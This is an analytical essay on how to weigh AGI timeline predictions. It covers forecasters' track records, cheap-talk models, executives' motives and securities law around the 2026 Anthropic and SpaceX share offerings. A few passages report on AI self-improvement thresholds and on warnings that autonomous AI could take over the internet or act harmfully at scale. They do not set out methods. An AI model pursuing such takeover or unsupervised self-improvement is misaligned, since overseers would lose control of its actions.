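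Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. He writes that events overall moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, though this is its authors' own estimate, not an independent one. At that pace, something the scenario placed six months ahead would take about 6.7 to 8.6 months, well inside the range for company leaders. The scenario, which many accused of hype, may therefore have been closer on timing than the leaders were.

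### Six months that took six to eighteen

Panellists on LEAP answer a fixed list of questions with numbers. Company leaders make predictions in interviews, essays and posts, mostly without probabilities, so anyone grading them has to choose which remarks to count. The average delay depends heavily on that choice. One way to test the six-to-18-month rule is to apply it to claims that other people picked. If leaders' predictions take one to three times as long as stated, the claims discussed so far should have come true in these periods.

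| Claim | Time allowed | One to three times as long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: 90% of code | 6 months | September 2025 to September 2026 | Fits, if he meant Anthropic |
| Altman, January 2025: agents | 12 months | End of 2025 to end of 2027 | Too early to say |
| Musk, March 2024: smarter than any human | 21 months | December 2025 to June 2029 | Too early to say |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: chess | 10 years | 1968 to 1988 | Fails (1997) |
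| Simon, 1965: any human work | 20 years | 1985 to 2025 | Fails |

Only Amodei's claim supports the rule, and it does so on the reading most favorable to him. The two old predictions show that tripling the time in a confident prediction hasn't always been enough, but they aren't fair counterexamples, because Todd was describing present-day company leaders and claims about the next few months. The rule also allows such long delays that disproving it takes years. Musk, for example, could be three and a half years late and still fit it.

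When a prediction has no stated probability, a grader can measure its delay only by treating the date as though the speaker had been certain of it. Suppose a leader says "six months" and means the most likely time. If the forecast is log-normal with a spread σ of 0.61, the value fitted earlier to Kokotajlo's forecast, the median is 6 × e^(0.61²), or 8.7 months. The event then has a 27% chance of arriving within six months, a 61% chance of taking six to 18 months, and a 12% chance of taking longer.

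A perfectly calibrated leader who quoted the single most likely date (the mode) would therefore produce roughly the delays that Todd describes. We can't tell from his finding whether leaders are quoting modes, are really too optimistic, or are engaging in sales talk, as critics suspect. Someone who only needs a usable date can make the same correction whichever explanation is right, but checking whether the leaders are overconfident requires their probabilities.

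### How other forecasters did

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest test of outside forecasters, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The 169 participants were superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to AI achievements that later happened.

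| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This may reflect optimism about their own field rather than inside knowledge that company leaders would share, because experts were also more optimistic on the tournament's climate questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year,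 compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. People who always expect their own field to move fast will look well informed whenever it does. AI company leaders may look well informed for the same reason, since their predictions are coming due in a period of very fast progress.

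Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. This algorithm would be a good baseline for company leaders too. If it predicts next year's test scores as well as a chief executive does, the executive's inside knowledge isn't adding much to the forecast.

The forecasters in the 2025 AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, had an outlook much closer to the companies'. Of the 421 forecasters, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and very close on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems (a forecast of 1.1 against an actual score of 1.13). It was too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs (88%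 against 80.9%), and too low on the hacking test Cybench (62% against 82%) and on OSWorld, which tests everyday computer use (60% against 72.6%).

Around the start of 2025, this group expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of that year. In August, Todd forecast only 32% by the end of 2026. Most of the LEAP panel expected even less, though they had seven more months of information than this group and were predicting over a longer period. Readers of an AI newsletter did better, probably because they gave more weight to the recent rate of improvement.

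Their largest error was on revenue, which they underestimated by almost half. Many had assumed it would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew about 4.8-fold, according to Epoch AI. They overestimated public attention, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

AI researchers as a whole have an inconsistent record. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes two surveys that asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or beating people at the game Angry Birds. By early 2023, the 352 researchers who answered in 2016 had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. A mostly new group answered the same questions in 2022. Nine milestones then arrived sooner than the group's median forecast, and none arrived later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers'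 90% ranges. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that they had placed four to ten years away.

Alexander suggests that researchers were using a number of years to express how hard a task sounded. Researchers in 2016 said a fairly hard-sounding task was "five to ten years away", and researchers in 2022 said the same, although AI could nearly do it by then. If so, the 2016 group looked skilful because AI happened to progress at the rate their answers implied.

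The same weakness probably explains a much larger error. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, though formal validation could take several years. Todd was also badly wrong, having given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

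### Why ledgers and Todd disagree

Company leaders have scored poorly on lists of graded predictions. In the AI Forecast Ledger, one of five settled claims came true. Of 11 predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded, one was correct, one was partly correct and nine were false to some degree, eight of them because less happened than predicted. Yet Todd finds that leaders predicted advances only slightly too early, and that nearly everyone else predicted them too late. Both findings can be right, because the lists count missed deadlines, while Todd measures how late the advances came.

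If a forecaster predicts that ten things will each happen within six months, and all ten happen after eight, someone counting missed deadlines would record ten misses. Someone measuring delay would find that each prediction was two months late and call the forecaster very good. A sceptic who had said "ten years" for all ten would have missed no deadlines, despite being wrong by more than nine years each time.

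The Millennium Prize problem is a real example. In 2024 Aidan McLau, whose prediction is on jessicata's list, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve such a problem in 2025. The verdict is "false", and rightly so. But AI seems to have solved one about nine months after that deadline, which would make the researchers' median about 28 years too late. In a count of missed deadlines, McLau has one and the researchers have none. (The comparison ignores McLau's condition about the type of model.)

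Ledgers also attract early predictions for other reasons. jessicata points out that people who make striking claims about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot from AI. Successes can also pass unnoticed. A comment under *The case for AGI by 2030*, the 2025 article whose forecasts Todd later graded, quotes an older interview in which Amodei said that in two or three years AI might seem like "a generally well educated human" over an hour's conversation. Few people would now dispute that it can. The claim isn't among the 11 in the AI Forecast Ledger, perhaps because it no longer seems remarkable.

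Counting how many deadlines were met works better for someone who has to act by a certain date. A company that stopped hiring programmers in September 2025 because of Amodei's prediction would have been short of programmers, even though Anthropic reached 90% four months later. For judging AGI dates, the length of the delay seems more informative, because missing by one year is very different from missing by thirty, but the average has to include predictions that haven't come true yet.

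### From benchmarks and revenue to AGI

Almost all the predictions that have proved right or wrong so far were about test scores, revenue or narrow milestones. That record is useful for judging predictions of AGI dates only if more of the same kind of progress leads to AGI.

Mathematics is the best evidence that progress on benchmarks carries over to original work. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in the same month that it reached 94% on FrontierMath, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had expected a gap between FrontierMath and original work, in line with the common objection that solving problems with known answers is a long way from discovering anything new. In 2025, the benchmark was a better guide than that objection to what mathematicians would see in 2026.

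Revenue growth supports the same view. A company can tune its models to do well on a test, but customers don't keep paying for a model just because it scores well. When revenue grows faster than almost all outsiders expected, the models are probably becoming more useful as well as better at tests.

The outsiders' errors also weaken their later dates. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. It is hard to put much trust in that 1% when the same group gave only 2.3% to the Olympiad result. But the results so far support only a modest shift toward the experts. A reader who trusted the two groups equally would start at 5%. If the four AI results count as one piece of evidence, because they all depended on fast progress, the Bayes factor for the experts is about 24.6/9.7, or 2.5, and the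 reader moves to 6.7%. If they count as four independent results, the factor is 65 and the reader moves to 8.9%. The experts forecast these results better than the superforecasters but still underestimated the pace of progress, so an accurate forecast could well be higher than either group's.

The Forecasting Research Institute, however, used the tournament to test whether short-run accuracy goes with any particular view of the long run, and found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and the risks they gave for the period to 2100. Those risks were probabilities of catastrophe rather than dates for AGI, so the result is only indirect evidence. The AI Digest survey is more direct evidence, and it also found that people with early and late dates for human-level machines were about equally accurate. The researcher surveys are another reason for caution, because one group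 looked excellent on milestones up to 2022 and the next group did very badly on the same list.

There is also reason to expect the link to be weak. AI companies made large gains in 2025 by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Many people in the industry hoped the models would also get better at messier work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how that hope faded during the year, as the models improved greatly at mathematics, logic and code but not as much elsewhere. Success in mathematics should therefore be the weakest evidence about other fields, which somewhat weakens the best argument on the other side.

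The more demanding definitions of AGI depend on that messier work. Redwood Research interprets Amodei's "powerful AI" as requiring a system that can advance AI research without human help, at least as fast as people would. Epoch AI notes that even RE-Bench, a benchmark built to track AI research, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, unlike a real project with millions of lines of code. Most of the forecasters who underestimated how fast test scores would rise correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any.

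The record seems to be a good guide to predictions about automating programming and the parts of research that a computer can check. Forecasters who put those decades away now have little evidence for their view. The record is a weaker guide to predictions of AGI as OpenAI's charter broadly defines it, which includes work that nobody has yet tested AI on properly. A reader who has raised the probability of early automated research should also raise the probability of early AGI, but by less.

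Applying the leaders' record to an AGI date requires an assumption about how the delay depends on the length of the forecast. In October 2026, Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away. If leaders' predictions come true up to 12 months late regardless of forecast length, that means October 2028 to October 2030. If they take up to three times as long as stated, the range extends to October 2035. The three graded claims are not enough to choose between these assumptions, since none covered more than 21 months. Musk's July 2020 claim, which allowed five years for AI "vastly smarter than humans", suggests the wider range. It was already 16 months overdue in November 2026, when even the AI Futures Project still considered AI that beats top experts at virtually everything to be in the future.

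## Allowing for a company's interest in its own predictions

Most people who give AGI dates in interviews work for companies that gain or lose depending on what the public expects. Few of them have a long record of predictions with known outcomes, so a reader also has to ask how likely they would be to give the same date if they didn't believe it.

### Motives for an early date and for a late one

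Money is the most obvious motive. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 each for the 980 million shares in its initial public offering. Existing shareholders were selling only 2.4% of them, so nearly all the money went to the company. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In a sale that large, slightly more enthusiasm among investors can bring in a lot more money. The price was $5 above the top of the planned range, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), and that difference brought the company about $4.8 billion. Nobody can say how much of the demand came from talk of self-improving AI, but any company in this position has a reason to encourage such talk.

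An early date also helps with recruitment, since an engineer who thinks AGI is two years away won't want to spend those years at a slower company. It also makes a request to government more urgent. Anthropic's unhedged claim that powerful AI would arrive during the current US administration came in a document asking that administration to act. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That may weaken the profit motive, but it gives the company more reason to want influence over policy.

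Companies also have reasons to name a late date, or no date, though these get less attention. A legislator who expects AGI in 2028 has a reason to regulate in 2027, and workers who expect to lose their jobs may turn against the company that tells them so. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, a sarcastic commentary from an analyst firm, accuses the industry of dropping its talk of replacing people once it caused political trouble. A company that trails its rivals may also want investors to think it has time to catch up. The same executive can therefore have a reason to suggest an earlier date to investors than to legislators.

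### What cheap talk can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, even if it is false. Predicting an AGI date in an interview is close to cheap talk. Musk had already missed two of his predicted dates for superhuman AI when SpaceX, which had bought his AI company in February 2026, raised $75 billion.

Cheap talk can still carry information if the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much, and its model is easy to apply to dates. Suppose a chief executive privately expects AGI on some date in the next 20 years, and listeners think the executive is equally likely to have any date in that range in mind. The executive wants them to believe a date two years too early, which would help the share price, but doesn't want a bigger error, because customers who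 plan around a badly wrong date will be angry later. The listeners know the executive has these incentives.

Exact dates can't stay credible under these conditions. If listeners believed "eight years", an executive who expected ten would say "eight". Listeners would learn to add two years, the executive would then say "six", and so on. But listeners can still believe an executive who chooses between two vague messages. The executive says "soon" when expecting AGI within 14 years and "not soon" otherwise, and listeners take these to mean about seven years and about 17. An executive who expects exactly 14 years would like listeners to believe 12, which is five years from both seven and 17, so either message works equally well. Executives who expect AGI earlier do better by saying "soon", and those who expect it later do better by saying "not soon", so none of them gains by sending the wrong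 message.

If the bias is one year instead of two, the executive can credibly send three distinct messages. Listeners should ignore the executive completely if the bias is five years or more. Real listeners don't know the size of the bias, and many don't correct for it, so these numbers mean little. But it seems right that a biased speaker's "soon" covers a much wider span than the word suggests, and that the exact year in a promotional remark adds little information beyond "soon".

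### From words to belief, and from belief to fact

A reader can apply the same idea by estimating how likely the executive would be to say "soon" if they believed it, and how likely if they didn't. Suppose these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. The Bayes factor is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a reader who gave even odds that the executive believed in early AGI should move to 60%.

The result depends mostly on the second estimate. Throughout the table, an executive who believes AGI is coming soon says so with probability 0.9, and the reader starts at 50%.

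| Chance of saying "soon" without believing it | Chance of belief after "soon" | Chance of belief after anything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% |

In the third row, the reader's estimate moves ten points if the speaker says "soon" and 30 if the speaker refuses to say it. Caution is more informative than optimism when everyone expects the speaker to be optimistic. A statement against the speaker's interest is also more informative. Suppose an executive who fears regulation would tell a Senate committee "soon" with probability 0.5 if they believed it and 0.1 if they didn't. The factor is then 5, and the reader's estimate rises from 50% to 83%.

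The last row shows the cynic's case, in which executives would say "soon" whatever they believed. Their statement then gives the reader no information, so the reader's estimate stays at 50%. A motive to exaggerate is not a reason to expect the opposite of what an interested party predicts, though many critics treat it as one. Expecting the opposite would make sense only if executives were less likely to say "soon" when they believed it than when they didn't.

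All these figures concern what the executive believes. Allowing for the chance that the belief is wrong usually shrinks their effect on the reader's forecast a good deal. Suppose the reader gives AGI by the end of 2030 a 40% chance, and thinks the executive would believe in that date with probability 0.8 if AGI is really coming by then and 0.3 if it isn't. Before the executive speaks, the reader therefore puts the chance that the executive believes it at 50%. Confirming the belief would raise the reader's forecast to 64%, and ruling it out would lower the forecast to 16%. After hearing the executive say "soon," the reader is 60% sure that the executive believes it, so the new forecast is 0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 16%, or about 45%, five points higher than before. If the same executive says "soon" again next month, the forecast should hardly change, because someone who would say it once without believing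 it would probably say it again.

Choosing a number like 0.6 is hard. The best evidence is what the same person said when the motive was weaker. By the end of 2009, before DeepMind existed, Legg had been predicting 2025 for about ten years, so the wish to raise money for DeepMind can't explain the date's origin. OpenAI's case is less clear. Its contract with Microsoft gave it a reason to declare AGI early until the two companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026. Within months, OpenAI's leaders were giving even earlier dates than before. That motive evidently didn't explain the dates, although others remained, including a possible sale of shares by OpenAI.

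### How reliable is guessing at motives?

It is possible to find a self-interested motive for almost any predicted date. When LeCun was at Meta, which was spending heavily on AI, he said that human-level AI might take a decade or much longer. That seems to go against his employer's interest. But he was also promoting a different line of research from the large language models his rivals were building, and a late date helped his case. If self-interest can explain an early date and a late date equally well, an observer learns nothing by explaining either one that way.

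The timing of a prediction is also weak evidence. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Three days later, it published an essay warning that AI might soon improve itself without much human involvement. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company was preparing to go public. The Miami Herald wrote more strongly that the safety message and the growth machine "run on the same calendar".

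If a company publishes one such warning a month, on no particular schedule, the chance that one falls within three days of a given announcement is about one in five. Even if a company that timed its warnings for effect would always hit that window, the coincidence would favour deliberate timing by a factor of only about 5. And a company can time a warning deliberately and still mean it. The essay also asked the world to keep open the option of pausing AI development. A pause might preserve a leading company's position, but it would also stop the growth that new shareholders were about to pay for.

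Critics have interests as well. Constellation Research, which called Anthropic's essays "marketing gold", sells research and advice to companies that buy technology, and it benefits from a reputation for seeing through hype. That interest doesn't refute its criticism, and for the same reason Anthropic's share sale doesn't refute the essay.

The "deep hype" argument of Belsunces Gonçalves is the most developed version of the case from motive. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but deep hype survives because it promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. This kind of promise suits venture capitalists, who will fund a company without profits if the possible returns are large enough. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a "sociotechnical fiction", an imagined technology that people treat as a technical matter because it comes from scientists and engineers. The fiction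 may help to fulfil itself by attracting the resources needed to build AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that it also serves a political programme in which regulation looks obsolete and private companies look like the proper guardians of the future.

This account explains well how companies can raise money for years on promises that nobody can check, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a given date is wrong, because sincere executives who turned out to be right would also talk about transforming civilisation, attract speculative money and lobby governments. The paper is theoretical. It draws on selected statements by leaders and doesn't compare predictions with outcomes. Its emphasis on the distant future also fits Altman's "few thousand days" better than his prediction of August 2026, which had a deadline four months away. By then the date was definite, but the meaning of AGI was still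 undefined. Belsunces Gonçalves does list conceptual uncertainty alongside uncertainty about timing, and a scorer should probably expect the vagueness to shift from the date to the definition as deadlines approach.

### Overconfidence without a motive

Executives can also be overconfident when they have nothing to gain. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey studied more than 13,000 forecasts by US finance chiefs of the S&P 500's return over the coming year. Each forecast included a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges contained it.

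A wish to promote their companies can't easily explain this, because the finance chiefs were forecasting the whole market, and *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) notes that the survey never releases individual answers. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because thousands of forecasts shared the same few dozen market outcomes, including the 2008 crash, but the gap between 80% and 36% is very large.

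Later studies mostly had similar results. *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, by Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, covers 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. On average the finance chiefs' central forecasts were neither too high nor too low, but their ranges were far too narrow. After a miss they widened the next range considerably, though not enough. Jose Maria Barrero reported in 2022 that US managers forecasting their own firms' sales also weren't too optimistic on average, but underestimated how much sales would vary. They also expected recent good or bad results to last longer than they did. That tendency is a concern for AGI forecasts because the technology has just had two very good years.

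In the newest work, Graham and colleagues had a language model play individual finance chiefs and predict how optimistic each would say they were about the US economy, across 6,075 survey answers from 2002 to 2025. Each person's own earlier answers helped the predictions most. People therefore seem to have a fairly stable personal level of optimism, and a reader should compare an executive's latest remark with that executive's usual ones, because another "soon" from someone who always says "soon" adds little new information.

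The 36% figure allows a rough correction. On a bell curve, a range that should contain 80% of outcomes extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the centre, while one that contains 36% extends only 0.47. The finance chiefs' ranges should therefore have been about 2.7 times as wide. If Hassabis meant "two to three years" as an 80% range, stretching it by the same factor on a logarithmic scale, which suits waiting times, gives about 1.4 to 4.3 years, or March 2028 to January 2031.

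It isn't clear that the same factor applies to AI. Stock returns are close to unpredictable, whereas the head of an AI company can see unreleased models and decides part of what happens next. But finance chiefs give ranges that are too narrow even though they learn every year whether they were right, and nobody forecasting AGI has had that kind of feedback. A reader may need to widen a forecast's range with this correction and also shift its centre to allow for motive.

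### What the law lets a company predict

If a statement is more informative when the speaker risks something by making it, a legal filing should be more informative than an interview, because investors can sue over the filing. US securities law complicates this considerably.

Since 1995, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act has given companies a "safe harbour" from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, which are statements about their future plans or results. A company that labels a prediction as forward-looking and sets meaningful warnings beside it generally can't lose a suit merely because the prediction failed. Even without the warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. In 2017 Tesla said it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, but it fell far short. Shareholders sued, and in *Wochos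 v. Tesla* (2021) a federal appeals court held that the safe harbour protected the target.

Private companies get no such protection, because the safe harbour covers only companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Investors who buy in the offering can sue the company over an important false statement in its registration document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. A company about to sell shares therefore has a strong reason to leave an AGI date out of its prospectus, even if its leaders firmly believe it.

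A company that makes predictions in a prospectus still has some legal protection. Under a doctrine called "bespeaks caution", which courts developed before the 1995 rule and still apply to prospectuses, specific warnings can protect a company from liability for its predictions. In a 1993 case about bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, a court found that such warnings had made the prospectus's optimism about repaying the debt too unimportant to mislead a reasonable investor. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it proves wrong. The company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would need.

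Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, because they hold that no reasonable investor relies on it. In Anthropic's video for prospective shareholders, quoted by Inquisitr, Amodei said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". The remark is conditional and undated, and it's unclear what would count as a miracle. A court would very probably treat it as puffery, and a scorer can't grade it for much the same reasons. Executives who want to avoid legal trouble therefore have a reason to make the kinds of statements that are hardest to score.

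The rules on selling shares also limit what a company can say outside its prospectus. Anthropic's June notice gives little beyond the news of its draft filing, and cites the SEC rule that permits such short announcements. These rules may have affected the company's predicted dates. In May, according to Axios, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a chance of 60% or more that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark also co-wrote Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself*, but its timeline gives only "20XX?" for the stage at which agents can build and train models. An outsider can't tell whether lawyers wanted the date left out or the company never agreed with Clark's estimate.

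### Two prospectuses

SpaceX filed a revised prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 1 June 2026, less than five months after Musk said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2027 at the latest. The prospectus's glossary gives dates for several of the company's plans. SpaceX expected its Starship rocket to begin delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026 and to start launching a new generation of mobile-phone satellites in 2027. It expected to begin deploying AI computing satellites "as early as 2028". The glossary has entries for a launcher on the Moon and for civilisations that use all the energy of their star, but none for AGI. The closest entry is probably Macrohard, a project to create "a fully AI-operated software company", which has no date.

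A scorer could use the Starship prediction almost as it stands. It has a publicly observable event and a deadline of 31 December 2026, and "expect" implies a probability of 55% to 85%. The prediction about computing satellites is much weaker because it combines "expect" with "as early as", which on its own would suggest only 5% to 25% by the end of 2028.

The missing entry is very weak evidence that Musk had privately dropped his date. No rule requires a company to forecast AGI, and its lawyers would advise against it whether or not he still believed the date. If they would have left AGI out of the glossary 95% of the time if he believed it and 99% of the time if he didn't, the omission has a Bayes factor of 0.96, which barely lowers the probability that he believed it.

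Anthropic changed its filing while investors were reading it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing's passage on AI that speeds up AI research. The passage refers to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company reaches if it observes AI doubling the pace of progress, or expects it to.

| Version | What Anthropic wrote about faster research |
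|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, and the SEC cleared the sale the next day.

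"May imminently meet" is a forecast of a sort, and Anthropic declared it fulfilled after eight days. But Anthropic was judging its own forecast, and it based the verdict on what it expected from models that didn't exist yet. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had written in its safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

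Meeting the threshold is also some way short of AGI. The policy has a second test, closer to AGI, of whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to that. This remark is better evidence of the company's view of AGI dates than the announcement about the threshold.

Because of the filing, a scorer also needs to know whether Clark was predicting that an AI would be able to train its successor by 2028 or that one would actually do it. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), which translates the November passage into Chinese, reports that Anthropic did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. If Anthropic keeps to this, an AI could have the ability by 2028 and still not train its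 successor at Anthropic.

Where the same people have spoken in public and in filings, the public statements are the more specific ones.

| Subject | In public | In the filing |
|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than any human | Musk, January 2026: by the end of 2027 | SpaceX, June 2026: no glossary entry for AGI |
| AI that builds AI | Clark, May 2026: 60% or more by the end of 2028 | Anthropic, November 2026: pace of progress expected to double, no date |
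| Dangerous autonomous AI | Amodei, September 2026: within six to 12 months, AI could be capable of leading agents that take over the internet | Anthropic, October 2026: AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, sets the two statements in the last row side by side. The difference in legal risk between interviews and SEC filings would produce the same table even if executives believed everything they said in both, so the table doesn't show that they exaggerate in interviews and tell the truth to the SEC.

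### Why a cautious filing isn't the plain truth either

Risk warnings protect the company that writes them. Shareholders can sue over a danger that the company left out, but hardly anyone sues because a company warned of something that never happened, so lawyers include nearly every risk. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing and 38 in SpaceX's, which is more than 250 pages long. That difference may reflect how much the companies worry about AI, or how cautious their lawyers are. Before either prospectus was public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied the style with the warning that there is "no guarantee" a company's products won't bring about the collapse of civilisation, which would be true of any product, however harmless.

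*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Suppose a company's lawyers would include a warning about runaway AI with probability 0.98 if its leaders thought the danger was near and 0.9 if they thought it remote. A reader who initially gave a 50% chance that the leaders thought the danger was near would raise it only to about 52% after seeing the warning.

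A long list of dangers in a prospectus does not mean that the company has described them at full strength. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot", apparently to sound like a normal business. Mowshowitz also found that the core of Anthropic's business plan was to have AI build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. The prospectus therefore presents self-improving AI both as a risk and as the way the company hopes to win. IT之家 reports a similar suspicion among sceptics, who point out that a prospectus is partly an advertisement. A warning that AI may soon improve itself can also attract investors who want to own the first company to achieve this.

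Readers can learn more from the changes between versions than from the standing warnings. A company takes a legal risk when it describes something as a possibility after it has happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Facebook for presenting misuse of its users' data as hypothetical when some had already occurred. This risk may be why Anthropic changed a warning that it "may not identify" an acceleration into an admission that it had missed one before. The motive was perhaps purely legal, but the edit is still informative, because a company would hardly make such an admission if it were untrue.

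The claim to have met the threshold wasn't quite empty talk either, because under its policy Anthropic plans tighter security, closer recording of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports once it reaches the threshold, though in November it was still "evaluating the implications". If the company would make the claim with probability 0.4 when it believed it and 0.1 when it didn't, the claim multiplies the odds that the company believes it by 4. A reader who started at even odds then moves to 80%, which is far more than the standing warning can justify.

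The 80% is again the chance that Anthropic believes the claim. Investors had little evidence for judging whether the claim is right, because Anthropic had withheld its forecasts for future models from the public. METR, which had seen more, calculated from Anthropic's unpublished August figures that progress was already running at 1.97 times the earlier pace, just short of double. It thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it hadn't.

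## Reading investors' predictions against their money

An investment in AI is poor evidence of when the investor expects AGI. People can profit from AI without AGI, and they can sensibly bet on AGI while thinking it unlikely. Investors' predicted dates can still seem more trustworthy than an executive's because investors who predict AGI often have money invested in AI.

### Four investors and their dates

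Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has predicted very powerful AI for many years. In 2017 he expected a computer chip to reach an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years. His later statements appear in Tech Observer's *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son foresees Artificial General Intelligence within 10 years* (2023), CoinGeek, BusinessWorld's *SoftBank aims to become leading ‘artificial super intelligence’ platform provider* and Jiji Press's *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade* (2026).

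| When Son spoke | What he said | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AGI within ten years | By October 2033 |
| June 2024 | AGI in three to five years | June 2027 to June 2029 |
| June 2024 | Superintelligence within ten years | By June 2034 |
| June 2025 | SoftBank to be the biggest superintelligence platform within ten years | By June 2035 |
| June 2026 | He will aim to achieve superintelligence in his 70s | August 2027 to August 2037 |

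Son brought his latest date for AGI forward by more than four years in the nine months to June 2024. His latest date for artificial superintelligence (ASI) has since slipped by three years, but in 2024 he was predicting what AI would do, whereas in 2025 and 2026 he was describing what he wanted SoftBank to do. None of the deadlines has passed, and all will be hard to judge. He defines ASI as AI 10,000 times smarter than people, which nobody knows how to measure. He is also personally committed to the idea, and told shareholders that he was "born to realize ASI" (Fortune, 2024).

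His financial target is the easiest of his claims to check. In June 2026 he said he aimed to multiply SoftBank's net asset value by 14, to 1,000 trillion yen, within 16 years. That requires growth of about 18% a year, which a few very successful investors have achieved over long periods without superintelligence. SoftBank could therefore hit the target even if nobody builds superintelligence, or miss it because a rival does.

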